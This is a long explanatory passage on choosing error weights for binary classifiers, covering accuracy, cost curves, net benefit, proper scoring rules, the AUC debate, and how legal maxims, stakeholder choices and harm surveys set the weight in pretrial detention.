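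Many classifiers use this threshold without anyone having deliberately chosen it. In *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) describe it as the default for two standard methods, naive Bayes classifiers and decision trees. Researchers have also long relied on the error rate, which is 1 minus accuracy. In *Selecting a classification performance measure*, Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024) cite an earlier review in which about 97% of the performance results were error rates.

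### Arguments for and against equal weights

Calculating accuracy requires no information about the costs of errors, which are often hard to determine. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, says they are hard to determine even in financial services, where one might expect it to be easy. Two research teams that disagree about costs will still calculate the same accuracy from the same predictions, so they can compare results. Accuracy is also simple to interpret as the probability that the classifier is right about a person picked at random.

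Another argument for equal weights is symmetry. Swapping the labels "positive" and "negative" leaves accuracy unchanged, which is appropriate when neither class is special. Hand and colleagues give the example of a speech recogniser that distinguishes "yes" from "no". In fraud detection, however, missing a fraud and blocking an honest customer have different consequences, and Hand and colleagues argue that most problems are similarly asymmetric.

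The main reply is that a researcher who reports accuracy has still chosen a weight. Hand considers equal costs almost certainly inappropriate, because researchers adopt them for convenience without asking how serious each error is. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) points out that maximising accuracy in criminal sentencing treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally serious.

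The second example is prostate cancer, where a missed case can be fatal and treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. A patient who needs treatment also suffers its side effects, so the extra harm from missing a cancer is the harm of death minus that of the side effects. The extra harm from a false positive is the side effects alone. These are equal only if the side effects are half as bad as death, which few people who report accuracy would knowingly claim.

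Equal weights can still be a useful reference point for describing other choices. In the pooled population of groups A and B, the 0.5 threshold produces 300 false positives and 300 false negatives, an accuracy of 70%. A designer with c = 0.3 would lower the threshold, which prevents 200 false negatives, adds 300 false positives and reduces accuracy to 65%. This adds 1.5 false positives for each false negative prevented, and at c = 0.3 the designer would accept up to 2.33. A designer with c = 0.7 would raise the threshold, which prevents some false positives but adds more false negatives, and accuracy again falls to 65%. Accuracy below the benchmark is therefore not evidence of a mistake if the designer meant to use unequal weights.

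### Equal counts or equal rates

The balanced error is an alternative benchmark that is also meant to treat the two kinds of error equally, but it averages their rates instead of adding their counts. Youden's index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, equals 1 minus twice the balanced error, so the two measures always rank classifiers in the same order from best to worst.

Flagging nobody or flagging everyone always gives a balanced error of 50%, so a useless classifier can't look good because of the base rate. The drawback is that the weight of an individual error depends on who else is in the population. Within each group, the balanced error is equivalent to using c = 0.6 in A, where negatives are the smaller class, and c = 0.4 in B, where positives are the smaller class.

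These weights are also the best thresholds, as the balanced error of each rule confirms:

| Scores flagged | Balanced error, A | Balanced error, B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 and above | 41.7% | **33.3%** |
| 0.6 and above | **33.3%** | **33.3%** |
| 0.8 only | **33.3%** | 41.7% |
| None | 50% | 50% |

The threshold is 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, and it makes no difference whether the classifier flags people who score exactly at their group's threshold. The classifier would flag a new person with a risk of 0.5 in group B but not in group A.

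Accuracy counts every error equally, regardless of group, so maximizing it gives both groups a threshold of 0.5. Hand criticizes both equal costs and weights based on class size as choices of convenience.

### Rare outcomes

When an outcome is rare, a classifier can be accurate without detecting any positives. If 2% of people are positive, flagging nobody is 98% accurate. The textbook chapter *Classification* mentions a classifier that always predicts no traffic fatality in the next year, which would be right about almost everyone but useless for assessing risk.

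A good classifier can even make more errors than this trivial one. Hand and colleagues describe a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of both fraudulent and legitimate payments, when 1 payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. In a million payments, it catches 990 of the 1,000 frauds and wrongly flags 9,990 legitimate payments, so 91% of its flags are wrong. It makes 10,000 errors, while flagging nothing would make 1,000.

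Whether the detector is worth using depends on c. Compared with flagging nothing, it prevents 990 false negatives and adds 9,990 false positives, so it has the lower weighted loss only if one missed fraud is worse than about ten false alarms. A bank could plausibly take that view, but accuracy gives both errors the same weight. Balanced error gives a missed fraud the same weight as 999 false alarms.

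This can also happen when the outcome is common. In another of their examples, between 45% and 49% of people with any given set of observed characteristics are sick. Since nobody's risk exceeds one half, the most accurate classifier labels everyone healthy and misses every sick person, which is almost half the population.

Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, locate the problem in the weights rather than the class sizes. They compare two classifiers on 100 cases, of which 20 are positive:

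| | False positives | False negatives | Accuracy | Weighted loss, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 20 | 80% | 18 |
| Flags 45 cases | 30 | 5 | 65% | 7.5 |

When a false negative counts nine times as much as a false positive, the less accurate classifier has less than half the loss of the more accurate one. The ranking reverses at c = 1/3, where one false negative counts as much as two false positives.

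Lombardo and colleagues are right that predicting only the larger class is not a fault in itself, although Hand and colleagues say that putting everyone in one class defeats the purpose of classification. If the two errors are equally costly and nobody's risk exceeds one half, flagging anyone would do more harm than good. Correcting for class size would then flag more people and make the result worse.

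### Equal accuracy with opposite errors

Accuracy can also conceal differences between groups. With equal weights and a threshold of 0.5, groups A and B have the following results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 200 | 100 |
| False negatives | 100 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 16.7% |
| False negative rate | 16.7% | 50% |

The classifier is wrong about 300 people in each group, but the false positive rate is three times as high in A as in B, and the false negative rate is three times as high in B as in A. A fairness test based on equal accuracy would not detect this difference, and neither would one based on balanced error, which is 33.3% in both groups.

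The groups look equally well served only because the errors have equal weights. With the same flags and c = 0.7, the weighted loss is 170 in A and 130 in B. With c = 0.3, it is 130 in A and 170 in B. In COMPAS, where a false positive can mean detaining someone who would not have reoffended, the choice of c would determine which group appears to bear the heavier burden of errors.

### Cost curves

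A researcher who doesn't know c can compare classifiers at many values of it. A cost curve, which Drummond and Holte introduced, plots the lowest loss that a classifier can reach against the weight. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, explain the construction. Each threshold produces a fixed number of false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), so its weighted loss is

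FN + (FP − FN) × c

This is a straight line that starts at FN when c = 0 and ends at FP when c = 1. The cost curve follows whichever line is lowest at each value of c. For the pooled population it has five pieces:

| Error weight c | Best rule | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Flag everyone | 1,000c |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Flag 0.4 and above | 100 + 500c |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Flag 0.6 and above | 300 |
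| 0.6 to 0.8 | Flag 0.8 only | 600 − 500c |
| 0.8 to 1 | Flag nobody | 1,000 − 1,000c |

The loss is highest when the two errors have similar weights. When one kind of error has very little weight, flagging everyone or flagging nobody, depending on which error it is, keeps the loss low.

Drummond and Holte's horizontal axis shows the weight on the false negative rate (1 − r in the earlier conversion between counts and rates) rather than c. This weight combines c with the base rate, so a single plot covers changes in either. With a base rate of 50%, the weight equals 1 − c, so their curve runs in the opposite direction to the table.

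Suppose a second, coarser score assigns 0.3 to the 1,000 people who score 0.2 or 0.4 on the first, and 0.7 to those who score 0.6 or 0.8. It is also calibrated in the pooled population. At c = 0.5, the two scores flag the same people and have the same accuracy, so they tie on the benchmark. At c = 0.3 or c = 0.7, the coarser score has a loss of 300 and the finer one a loss of 250. The finer score is better wherever c is between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, and never worse elsewhere.

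In practice, one classifier is seldom at least as good as its rivals at every point of the ROC curve. Hand cites a study in which this happened on only one of ten data sets. When the curves cross, which classifier is better depends on c.

A cost curve is also optimistic, since it assumes the user will find the best threshold for every weight. Flach and colleagues note that the best threshold on the validation data may not be the best on new data.

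### Decision curves and net benefit

Medical researchers more often use decision curves, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. A decision curve plots net benefit, the number of true positives minus a penalty for false positives, divided by the number of people:

net benefit = [TP − c/(1 − c) × FP] / (number of people)

The penalty per false positive is the cost ratio. A clinician who would treat patients whose risk is above 10% has c = 0.1, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel the benefit of one necessary treatment.

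The next table gives the net benefit per 100 people in the pooled population. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of 0 at every weight.

| Error weight c | Finer score | Coarser score | Flag everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 0.3 | 32.1 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 0.5 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 8.3 | 0 | −66.7 |

With c = 0.1, neither score helps, because the best decision is to flag everyone whatever their score. With c = 0.3, the coarser score is no better than flagging everyone, while the finer one provides a gain equivalent to 3.6 more true positives per 100 people with no more false positives. With c = 0.7, only the finer score does better than flagging nobody.

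Flores and colleagues show that net benefit is the weighted loss in other units:

net benefit = base rate − (weighted loss per person) / (1 − c)

At any single value of c, the two measures therefore rank classifiers identically. The rankings can differ when the measures are averaged over several values of c, because net benefit divides the loss by 1 − c, which gives high values of c more influence. Flores and colleagues prefer to average the loss, arguing that average net benefit lacks a clear interpretation when patients differ in how they value the burden of treatment.

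### Proper scoring rules as averages of weighted losses

A scoring rule grades a predicted probability once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters can't expect a better grade by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. The best-known examples are the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), and the log loss, which is the average of −log of the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

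Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, subject to some technical conditions, a scoring rule is proper exactly when it is a weighted average of the losses from threshold decisions at different values of c. Flores and colleagues trace the integral formula for this average to Shuford and others in 1966, and credit Schervish with recognising it as a sum over decision problems with different cost ratios. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof under somewhat restrictive assumptions.

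The Brier score gives every value of c the same weight. Its derivation starts with one person with a score of q, whom the classifier flags whenever q is above c.

- If the person is negative, the classifier makes an error whenever c is below q, and the error costs c. The average loss is the integral of c from 0 to q, which is q²/2.
- If the person is positive, the classifier makes an error whenever c is at least q, and the error costs 1 − c. The average loss is the integral of 1 − c from q to 1, which is (1 − q)²/2.

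In both cases the result is half the squared difference between the score and the outcome. The average weighted loss per person, with c uniform between 0 and 1, is therefore half the Brier score. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) doubles the loss for each decision to get the Brier score exactly. Flores and colleagues state the result without the factor of 2. Omitting the factor changes the units but not the ranking of classifiers.

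The calculation holds for the pooled population. When a score is calibrated, people with a score of p contribute p(1 − p) to the Brier score on average, so the Brier score is the mean of 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, which is 0.20. The area under the cost curve is 200, or 0.10 per person, which is half the Brier score. The coarser score has a Brier score of 0.21. The two scores are equally accurate, but their Brier scores differ because the Brier score includes the weights at which the finer score does better.

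Other scoring rules weight the values of c differently. For the log loss, the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)), which is about 25 times as large at c = 0.01 as at c = 0.5. With this weight, the first integral becomes −log(1 − q), the log loss for a negative. The log loss is therefore suitable if decisions with very unequal costs matter most. Accuracy puts all the weight on c = 1/2. This makes it proper, but only weakly, because changing a forecast from 0.6 to 0.9 leaves the score the same.

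Choosing a proper scoring rule thus means choosing a distribution of error weights. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that different proper scoring rules often rank forecasts differently, and that there is no obvious reason to prefer one in general.

### Restricting the average to plausible weights

Uniform weights include values of c that nobody would use. Assel and colleagues made this criticism of the Brier score in 2017, arguing that clinicians care about only a narrow range of thresholds. Flores and colleagues respond by averaging the loss over only the range from a to b that experts consider plausible. Before calculating the squared differences, they move any value below a up to a and any value above b down to b. With s for the score, y for the outcome and an asterisk for the adjusted values, the average weighted loss per person is

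[mean of (y − s\*)² − mean of (y − y\*)²] / (2(b − a))

In the pooled population, with c between 0.2 and 0.4, the average loss is (0.25 − 0.20)/0.4 = 0.125 for the finer score and 0.1375 for the coarser score. The finer score's loss is therefore 9% lower in this range, compared with 5% lower on the full Brier score.

Flores and colleagues applied the method to breast cancer prevention. Guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk exceeds a threshold, which is 1.66%, 2% or 3% depending on the source. Flores and colleagues compared two logistic regression models with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One XGBoost version used an internal threshold of 2% during training.

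| | Standard XGBoost | XGBoost with 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, all weights | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Brier score, 1.66% to 3% | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Log loss, all weights | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Log loss, 1.66% to 3% | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The modified model had the worst score of the four over the full range but the best in the range that matters for the decision. A hospital that chose by the ordinary Brier score would have rejected it. The result comes from one data set, but it shows that the choice of weights can reverse a practical recommendation even when the measures are of the same type.

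### Hand's objection to the area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is another popular way to avoid choosing a weight. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting one half. A random score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. In the pooled population, the finer score has an AUC of 0.75 and the coarser one 0.70.

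Hand objected that the AUC contains weights after all, and that they change from one classifier to the next. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, give a short derivation. For a calibrated score with the threshold set to c,

AUC = 1 − (average weighted loss per person) / (2π(1 − π))

where π is the base rate and the average is over values of c drawn from the classifier's own scores.

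For the finer score, c is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability. The losses per person are 0.10, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, which average 0.125, so the AUC is 1 − 0.125/0.5 = 0.75. For the coarser score, c is 0.3 or 0.7, the loss is 0.15 in both cases, and the AUC is 0.70. Thus a quarter of the weight in the finer score's evaluation goes to the case where a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, while the coarser score's evaluation gives that case no weight. But how bad it is to miss a cancer can't depend on which model the hospital uses. Hand compares evaluating scores this way to measuring two people's heights with rulers marked in different units.

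The objection also applies to comparisons between groups. For a calibrated score, the average value of c is the average score, which equals the base rate. The AUC therefore uses an average c of 0.6 in group A and 0.4 in group B, the same values as minimising the balanced error. Both groups have an AUC of 0.725, so the AUC also doesn't show their opposite errors.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, averages the loss over one fixed distribution of c for all classifiers. The original default distribution has density 6c(1 − c), which is highest at c = 1/2 and falls to zero at c = 0 and c = 1. Hand preferred this to a uniform distribution because extreme weights seem less likely in practice. The H-measure is the proportional reduction in average loss compared with a classifier that can't separate the classes. The finer score has an H-measure of 0.23.

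Because the H-measure uses a fixed distribution, it is one of Schervish's averages, on a different scale. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) describes the H-measure as an independent rediscovery of proper scoring rules.

The default distribution is still a judgement about costs. For populations with unequal class sizes, *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) replaced it with an asymmetric distribution that peaks where c equals the base rate. Hand and Anagnostopoulos reason that errors on a small class must be costly, since otherwise one could misclassify the whole class with little loss. This reasoning is sensible for fraud, but the new distribution brings back a weight that depends on class size, which Hand had earlier called a choice of convenience. They recommend that researchers choose their own distribution when they can.

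### Replies in defence of the AUC

Flach and colleagues replied that the inconsistency arises from Hand's assumption that users always choose the best threshold. They consider a user who picks a person at random and uses that person's score as the threshold, whatever the value of c. If c is uniform, the expected loss falls in a straight line as the AUC rises, and the distribution of c is the same for every classifier. At a base rate of 50%, the weighted loss per person is

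(1 − AUC)/4 + 1/8

This makes the AUC coherent, but the user it describes makes poor decisions. For that user, even a perfect ranking would have an expected loss of 0.125, while the finer score, though imperfect, has an expected loss of 0.10 with the threshold set to c.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues offer a more realistic defence, in which the user decides what share of people to flag. The share equals the weight on a false negative, 1 − c, so a user with c = 0.3 flags the 70% with the highest scores. The AUC is the right measure for this method too, if c is uniform. They compare two models on one data set, with losses on a scale twice that of the weighted loss per person:

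| | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.791 | 0.671 |
| Brier score | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Expected loss, threshold always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Expected loss, threshold set by c | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Expected loss, share flagged set by c | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranks people better but gives worse probabilities, so it is the better choice for someone who uses only the ranking but not for someone who takes the probabilities at face value. This is a strong argument for the AUC when scores are poorly calibrated, although recalibrating the model would be another way to benefit from its ranking.

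Hand and Anagnostopoulos partly accepted the defence. *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...* (2013) shows that the inconsistency remains when costs are replaced with the proportion of correct classifications, so it doesn't depend on a cost-based interpretation. But they agree that the AUC is coherent for screening with a quota. If a clinic can investigate only a fixed share of patients, whether it investigates one patient should depend on the others' scores, and different classifiers need different thresholds. The AUC then treats all possible shares as equally likely, which they think is seldom appropriate.

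The disagreement is therefore mostly about how people use scores. Hand's objection is decisive when someone has a calibrated score and a view about c, and can flag as many people as that view requires. The AUC remains a sound measure of how well a score ranks people, which nobody in this debate disputes.

### Which measures researchers report

Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness and accountability) and CHIL (health). They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to identify the papers with binary classifiers and list the measures each reported. They then had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reread those papers, and checked a few by hand.

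| Share of papers with binary classifiers that report | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

At CHIL, 78.8% of these papers reported the AUC. Proper scoring rules appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. The equal-weight benchmark was thus most common at the conference devoted to fairness, where leaving the weight unexamined can hide the kind of difference seen between groups A and B.

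In spot checks, the language model identified accuracy and the two area measures well. Precision and recall (predictive value and the true positive rate) sometimes required judgement, because papers also mention them when discussing curves. There were only a handful of manual checks, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

Flores and colleagues recommend choosing a measure by asking whether each decision is independent or a quota limits the number of flags, and whether the error weight is known when the model is chosen.

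| | Independent decisions | Fixed number of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Weight or number known | Net benefit | Precision or recall among those flagged |
| Weight or number uncertain | Brier score or log loss, preferably over a plausible range | AUC |

Accuracy belongs in the first cell because it is net benefit with c = 1/2. The researchers who ran the survey believe that most real applications involve independent decisions and uncertain weights, and they conclude that papers mostly report the wrong measures. The survey supports this conclusion less directly than it supports the counts. The second language model judged the decisions in the papers to be overwhelmingly independent, but the researchers left that result out of their summary because the judgment required more complex reasoning. The survey also did not establish how many papers addressed a specific decision. A paper that compares learning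 algorithms on standard data sets may have no costs on which to base the weights. Accuracy is then a defensible convention, as long as nobody assumes that the algorithm with the highest accuracy is the best classifier for a clinic or a court.

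## Where the error weight comes from

A clinic or court that doesn't want to count both errors equally needs a weight other than one half. People have taken this weight from financial accounts, legal maxims, meetings with officials and surveys. The weights differ widely, partly because they are based on different people's losses.

### Measured costs

The most direct method is to add up what each error costs. Lombardo and colleagues give the example of bankruptcy prediction. An auditor who judges a failing company solvent may be liable to its creditors and shareholders, while a solvent company judged to be failing may find it harder to borrow. Lombardo and colleagues cite a 1977 estimate by Altman, Haldeman and Narayanan that one missed bankruptcy is as bad as about 35 false alarms, and a later estimate by Etheridge, Sriram and Hsu of between 10 and 50. With bankruptcy as the positive outcome,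 a ratio of 35 gives c = 1/36, so the auditor should flag any company whose risk of failure is above 2.8%. Ratios of 10 and 50 give thresholds of 9.1% and 2.0%.

Such ratios are sensitive to the smaller of the two costs. Suppose a bank loses 70 cents of every dollar it lends to a company that fails, and gives up 2 cents of profit on every dollar it refuses to lend to a sound one. The ratio is 35. If the lost profit is really 1 cent, the ratio is 70, and if it is 4 cents, 17.5. The lost profit is easy to misjudge by this much because it depends on what the bank does with the money instead. In Lombardo and colleagues' model of consumer credit, the bank lends it to another customer, who may also default, so the cost of refusing a good borrower depends on how risky the other applicants are.

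The weight also depends on how well the intervention works. In another of their examples, a company predicts which customers are about to leave and offers them an incentive to stay. The offer costs M whether or not the customer was going to leave. It persuades a departing customer to stay 25% of the time, so the company loses an average of 0.25R by not making it, where R is the revenue from that customer. The formula that reduces four costs to one weight then gives c = M/(0.25R). For a $20 offer to a customer worth $400, c is 0.2. If the offer worked half as often, c would be 0.4, even though the customer would still be worth $400.

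Customers differ in value, so a single weight is only an average. In Lombardo and colleagues' simulations, ranking sets of predictions by average costs still gave nearly the same order as ranking them by true costs. The two rankings agreed less when about 2% of customers or fewer brought in more than 60% of the revenue, because the true cost then depends mainly on whether the classifier gets those few customers right.

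### Legal standards

The jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Here guilt is the positive outcome and a conviction is a flag. If the maxim means that one wrongful conviction is as bad as ten wrongful acquittals, the cost ratio is 10 and c = 10/11. A court should then convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 91%.

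Civil courts usually find for the side whose case is more likely than not to be true. This threshold of one half corresponds to equal weights for the two errors. Justice John Marshall Harlan explained why the civil and criminal standards differ in the US Supreme Court case *In re Winship* (1970). He reasoned that in a lawsuit over money, a mistake in favour of one side is generally no worse than a mistake in favour of the other, but convicting an innocent person is far worse than acquitting a guilty one.

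The number ten does not come from measurement. Writers in this tradition agree on which error is worse but not on how much worse. The judge Matthew Hale preferred five, John Fortescue twenty and Benjamin Franklin a hundred, which would put the threshold at 83%, 95% and 99% respectively.

The maxim can also be read as a target for the errors a court should expect, with ten wrongful acquittals for every wrongful conviction. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, explains that this ratio is not a standard of proof, because the number of errors at any threshold depends on which people come to trial and how strong the evidence is.

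The example population illustrates this if its scores are probabilities of guilt. Convicting only the people who score 0.8 produces 80 wrongful convictions and 280 wrongful acquittals in group A, or 3.5 wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. The same rule produces 20 and 320 in group B, a ratio of 16. To reach a ratio of ten, the court would have to convict about 54% of the people who score 0.8 in group A, and everyone who scores 0.8 plus about 13% of those who score 0.6 in group B. A threshold of 10/11 would convict nobody in either group.

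A court could even reach the ratio without looking at the evidence. If half of all defendants are guilty and the court convicts one in eleven at random, it will on average acquit ten guilty defendants for every innocent one it convicts.

US law doesn't set an error weight for pretrial detention, even a disputed one. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (Stevenson and Mayson, 2022) explains that the Constitution allows detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the person's interest in liberty. The courts have not specified how to compare the two.

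### Ratios chosen by stakeholders

When the law doesn't specify how to weight the two kinds of error, the developers of a risk tool can ask the officials who will use it. In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Optimal Transport*, Berk, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021) studied 300,000 people at arraignment, the hearing soon after an arrest at which a magistrate decides whether to release them. Their algorithm forecasts whether a released person will be arrested for a violent crime. It counts one missed violent arrest as equal to eight false alarms, so c = 1/9.

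Berk and colleagues describe the cost ratio as a policy choice that stakeholders make and the developer builds into the algorithm. They add that people rarely express these costs in money, since nobody knows how to price the suffering of a murder victim's family. If stakeholders don't choose a ratio, the algorithm will still apply one, and it may be far from what they would want.

In *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets*, an earlier version of the study, Berk and Kuchibhotla (2020) report that with this ratio, forecasts of violence were wrong 85% of the time and forecasts of no violence were wrong 5% of the time. This is about what one would expect from a threshold of 1/9, which flags anyone with at least an 11% risk. There were 7.4 false positives for every false negative. Together, these figures imply that the algorithm flagged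 roughly 30% of people when about 8% would go on to have a violent arrest. With equal weights, it would have flagged only people with more than a 50% risk, and at such a low base rate there would be very few of them.

According to *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021), stakeholders usually agree on cost ratios quickly, although different groups might well choose different ratios and get different results. Quick agreement is therefore weak evidence that a ratio is right, because it may only mean that the people who would have objected, such as defendants, were not consulted.

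Stakeholders can also judge false positives to be the worse error. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) provisionally counts a false positive as twice as bad as a false negative, which makes c = 2/3. The local jail was short of space, so false positives could do a lot of harm in total if the forecasts flagged many people for detention.

A study can make one error look less serious by reporting mainly on the other. In *Machine Learning Risk Assessment at Preliminary Arraignments for Domestic Violence*, Berk, Sorenson and Barnes (2016) summarise forecasts based on more than 28,000 cases. They explain that many stakeholders consider it far worse to release someone who will commit a brutal assault than to detain someone who won't. Forecasts of no new domestic violence arrest were right about 90% of the time. About 20% of the people whom magistrates released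 were arrested again for domestic violence within two years, and they suggest that following the forecasts could cut this to 10%. The summary doesn't give the cost ratio or the share of high-risk forecasts that were wrong, so readers can't tell how many unnecessary detentions the improvement would require.

Weights can also be a side effect of pursuing another goal. In a 2017 arraignment example, Berk and colleagues fitted separate models for black and white defendants and tuned them until forecasts of no violent arrest were about equally accurate, at 93% and 94%. The resulting models made about 4.2 false positives per false negative for black defendants, but 3.1 false negatives per false positive for white defendants. These error ratios are not themselves weights, but nobody had chosen the difference between them, which Berk and colleagues call treatment inequality.

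Many justice agencies never discuss how to weight false positives against false negatives. Russell (2020), in *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems*, cites the example of a validation report on a youth risk tool in Hennepin County, Minnesota, that didn't mention either.

### Surveys of harm

Researchers can measure some of the harm of detention in money. Crimbrary's *The Economic Costs of Pretrial Detention* (2021) quotes the abstract of a report that found people held in jail before trial lose almost $30,000 in present value. But this figure doesn't include the experience of being in jail, and it is hard to compare with the experience of being robbed.

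Stevenson and Mayson ask people to compare being jailed with being a crime victim directly, without putting a dollar value on either. For example, they ask whether respondents would rather spend a month in jail or be burgled, and how much jail time would be as bad as the burglary. In the podcast episode *The High Cost of Pretrial Detention*, from the University of Virginia School of Law, Stevenson recalls that they first worked out their own points of indifference, then tested them against other people's. Respondents imagine themselves as both the detainee and the victim, which echoes the philosopher John Rawls's idea that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their own position in society.

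The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were very consistent across race, gender and social class. They were also similar among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime, so the results are less likely to reflect an exaggerated fear of jail.

These answers can be turned into an error weight. Let D be the harm of detention to the person detained, and V the harm of the crime that detention would prevent. A detained person suffers D whether or not they would have committed the crime, so a true positive costs D, just as a false positive does. A false negative costs V and a true negative costs nothing. The four-cost formula gives

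c = D / (D + V − D) = D/V

The median respondent considers a month in jail as bad as an aggravated assault, so D = V and c = 1. Even if a magistrate were certain that the person would commit the assault, detaining them for a month would prevent only as much harm as it caused.

Actual risks are much lower. Stevenson and Mayson cite a validation study of COMPAS in which people in the highest risk group had a 2.5% chance of being rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to detain forty of them for a month to prevent one such arrest. Detention would be worthwhile only if the crime were at least forty times as bad as a month in jail.

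The survey doesn't cover harm to taxpayers, families or neighbourhoods. Stevenson and Mayson expect both jail and crime to cause such harm, and don't expect it to change the main result. The choice of which crime to compare with jail is a bigger uncertainty. The survey covers burglary, robbery and assault, but a small chance of murder could raise V a great deal. Respondents also disagree. The figures above are medians, so half of respondents consider jail less bad than those figures suggest.

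### Inferring a weight from comparisons

People who can't name a weight may still be able to say which of two results is worse. Lombardo and colleagues use such judgements to set limits on c. They describe five imaginary classifiers, which would make these errors on 1,000 cases with 50 positives:

| Imaginary classifier, from worst to best | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Flags everyone | 950 | 0 |
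| Wrong about 60% of both classes | 570 | 30 |
| Flags nobody | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong about 60% of negatives only | 570 | 0 |
| Wrong about 60% of positives only | 0 | 30 |

The order reflects the preferences of a hypothetical user, who considers flagging everyone worse than the classifier in the second row. The 380 false positives this adds must therefore outweigh the 30 false negatives it avoids, so a false negative is at most 12.7 times as bad as a false positive. The user also considers flagging nobody worse than the classifier in the fourth row. The 50 false negatives this adds must outweigh the 570 false positives it avoids, so a false negative is at least 11.4 times as bad as a false positive. These comparisons place c between 0.073 and 0.081.

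This range is much narrower than the one for bankruptcy, but its narrowness depends largely on the choice of 60%. With 50%, the same ranking would allow any ratio from 9.5 to 19. With 75%, the highest value that Lombardo and colleagues recommend, no weight fits the ranking, because the first comparison requires a ratio of at most 6.3 and the second requires at least 14.25. The user ranked flagging everyone last because an organisation can't respond to so many flags, and a fixed penalty per false positive doesn't represent that capacity limit well.

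Metric elicitation uses a person's answer to each comparison to choose the next one. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues developed the method in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (2019). It works because, as the threshold rises, the weighted loss falls until the threshold reaches c and then rises again. If a person prefers the results of one threshold to those of a slightly higher one, their c must be below the higher threshold.

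In the pooled population, the first question could be whether 600 false positives and 100 false negatives are better than 300 of each. A yes means c is below 0.4. The next question could be whether 1,000 false positives and no false negatives are better still. A no means c is above 0.2. These two answers set the threshold in this population, because nobody's score is between 0.2 and 0.4. With more finely graded scores, each answer can halve the remaining range, so ten answers would narrow c to an interval of about 0.001.

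Elicitation assumes that the person already has a stable weight and answers accordingly. If their answers shift with the wording of the question, elicitation still produces a weight that looks just as precise.

### Whose losses count

Stevenson and Mayson count the full harm of detention for everyone detained, including people who would have committed a crime, while Blackstone's ratio includes only harm to the innocent. This difference alone can change the weight by a factor of two or more. The next table keeps the median respondent's view that a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, and changes only how much of the detainees' harm counts.

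| Harm to detainees that counts | Error weight c |
|---|---|
| All of it, for everyone detained | 1 |
| All of it, but only for people who would not have committed the assault | 0.5 |
| One tenth, for everyone detained | 0.1 |
| One fortieth, for everyone detained | 0.025 |

At the weight in the last row, detaining the highest COMPAS risk group for a month would just break even if every violent rearrest were for an aggravated assault. Stevenson and Mayson suspect that courts discount the welfare of detainees, perhaps because people see them as criminals who have forfeited their liberty, or because they are disproportionately poor and black or brown. They argue that the presumption of innocence and the ban on punishment before trial rule out such a discount. But they admit that it can seem unjust to give someone who has made a credible threat the same consideration as the person threatened,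 and they don't resolve that conflict.

An institution may also count its own losses, as with the shortage of jail space in the failure-to-appear study. A new jail would remove the main reason for the 2-to-1 ratio without making a wrongly detained person any better off. Russell describes an incentive in the opposite direction. A crime by someone the court released is one large harm that the whole community notices, while unnecessary detentions are smaller harms to separate individuals. An official who wants to avoid blame would therefore choose a lower c than someone who adds up everyone's losses.

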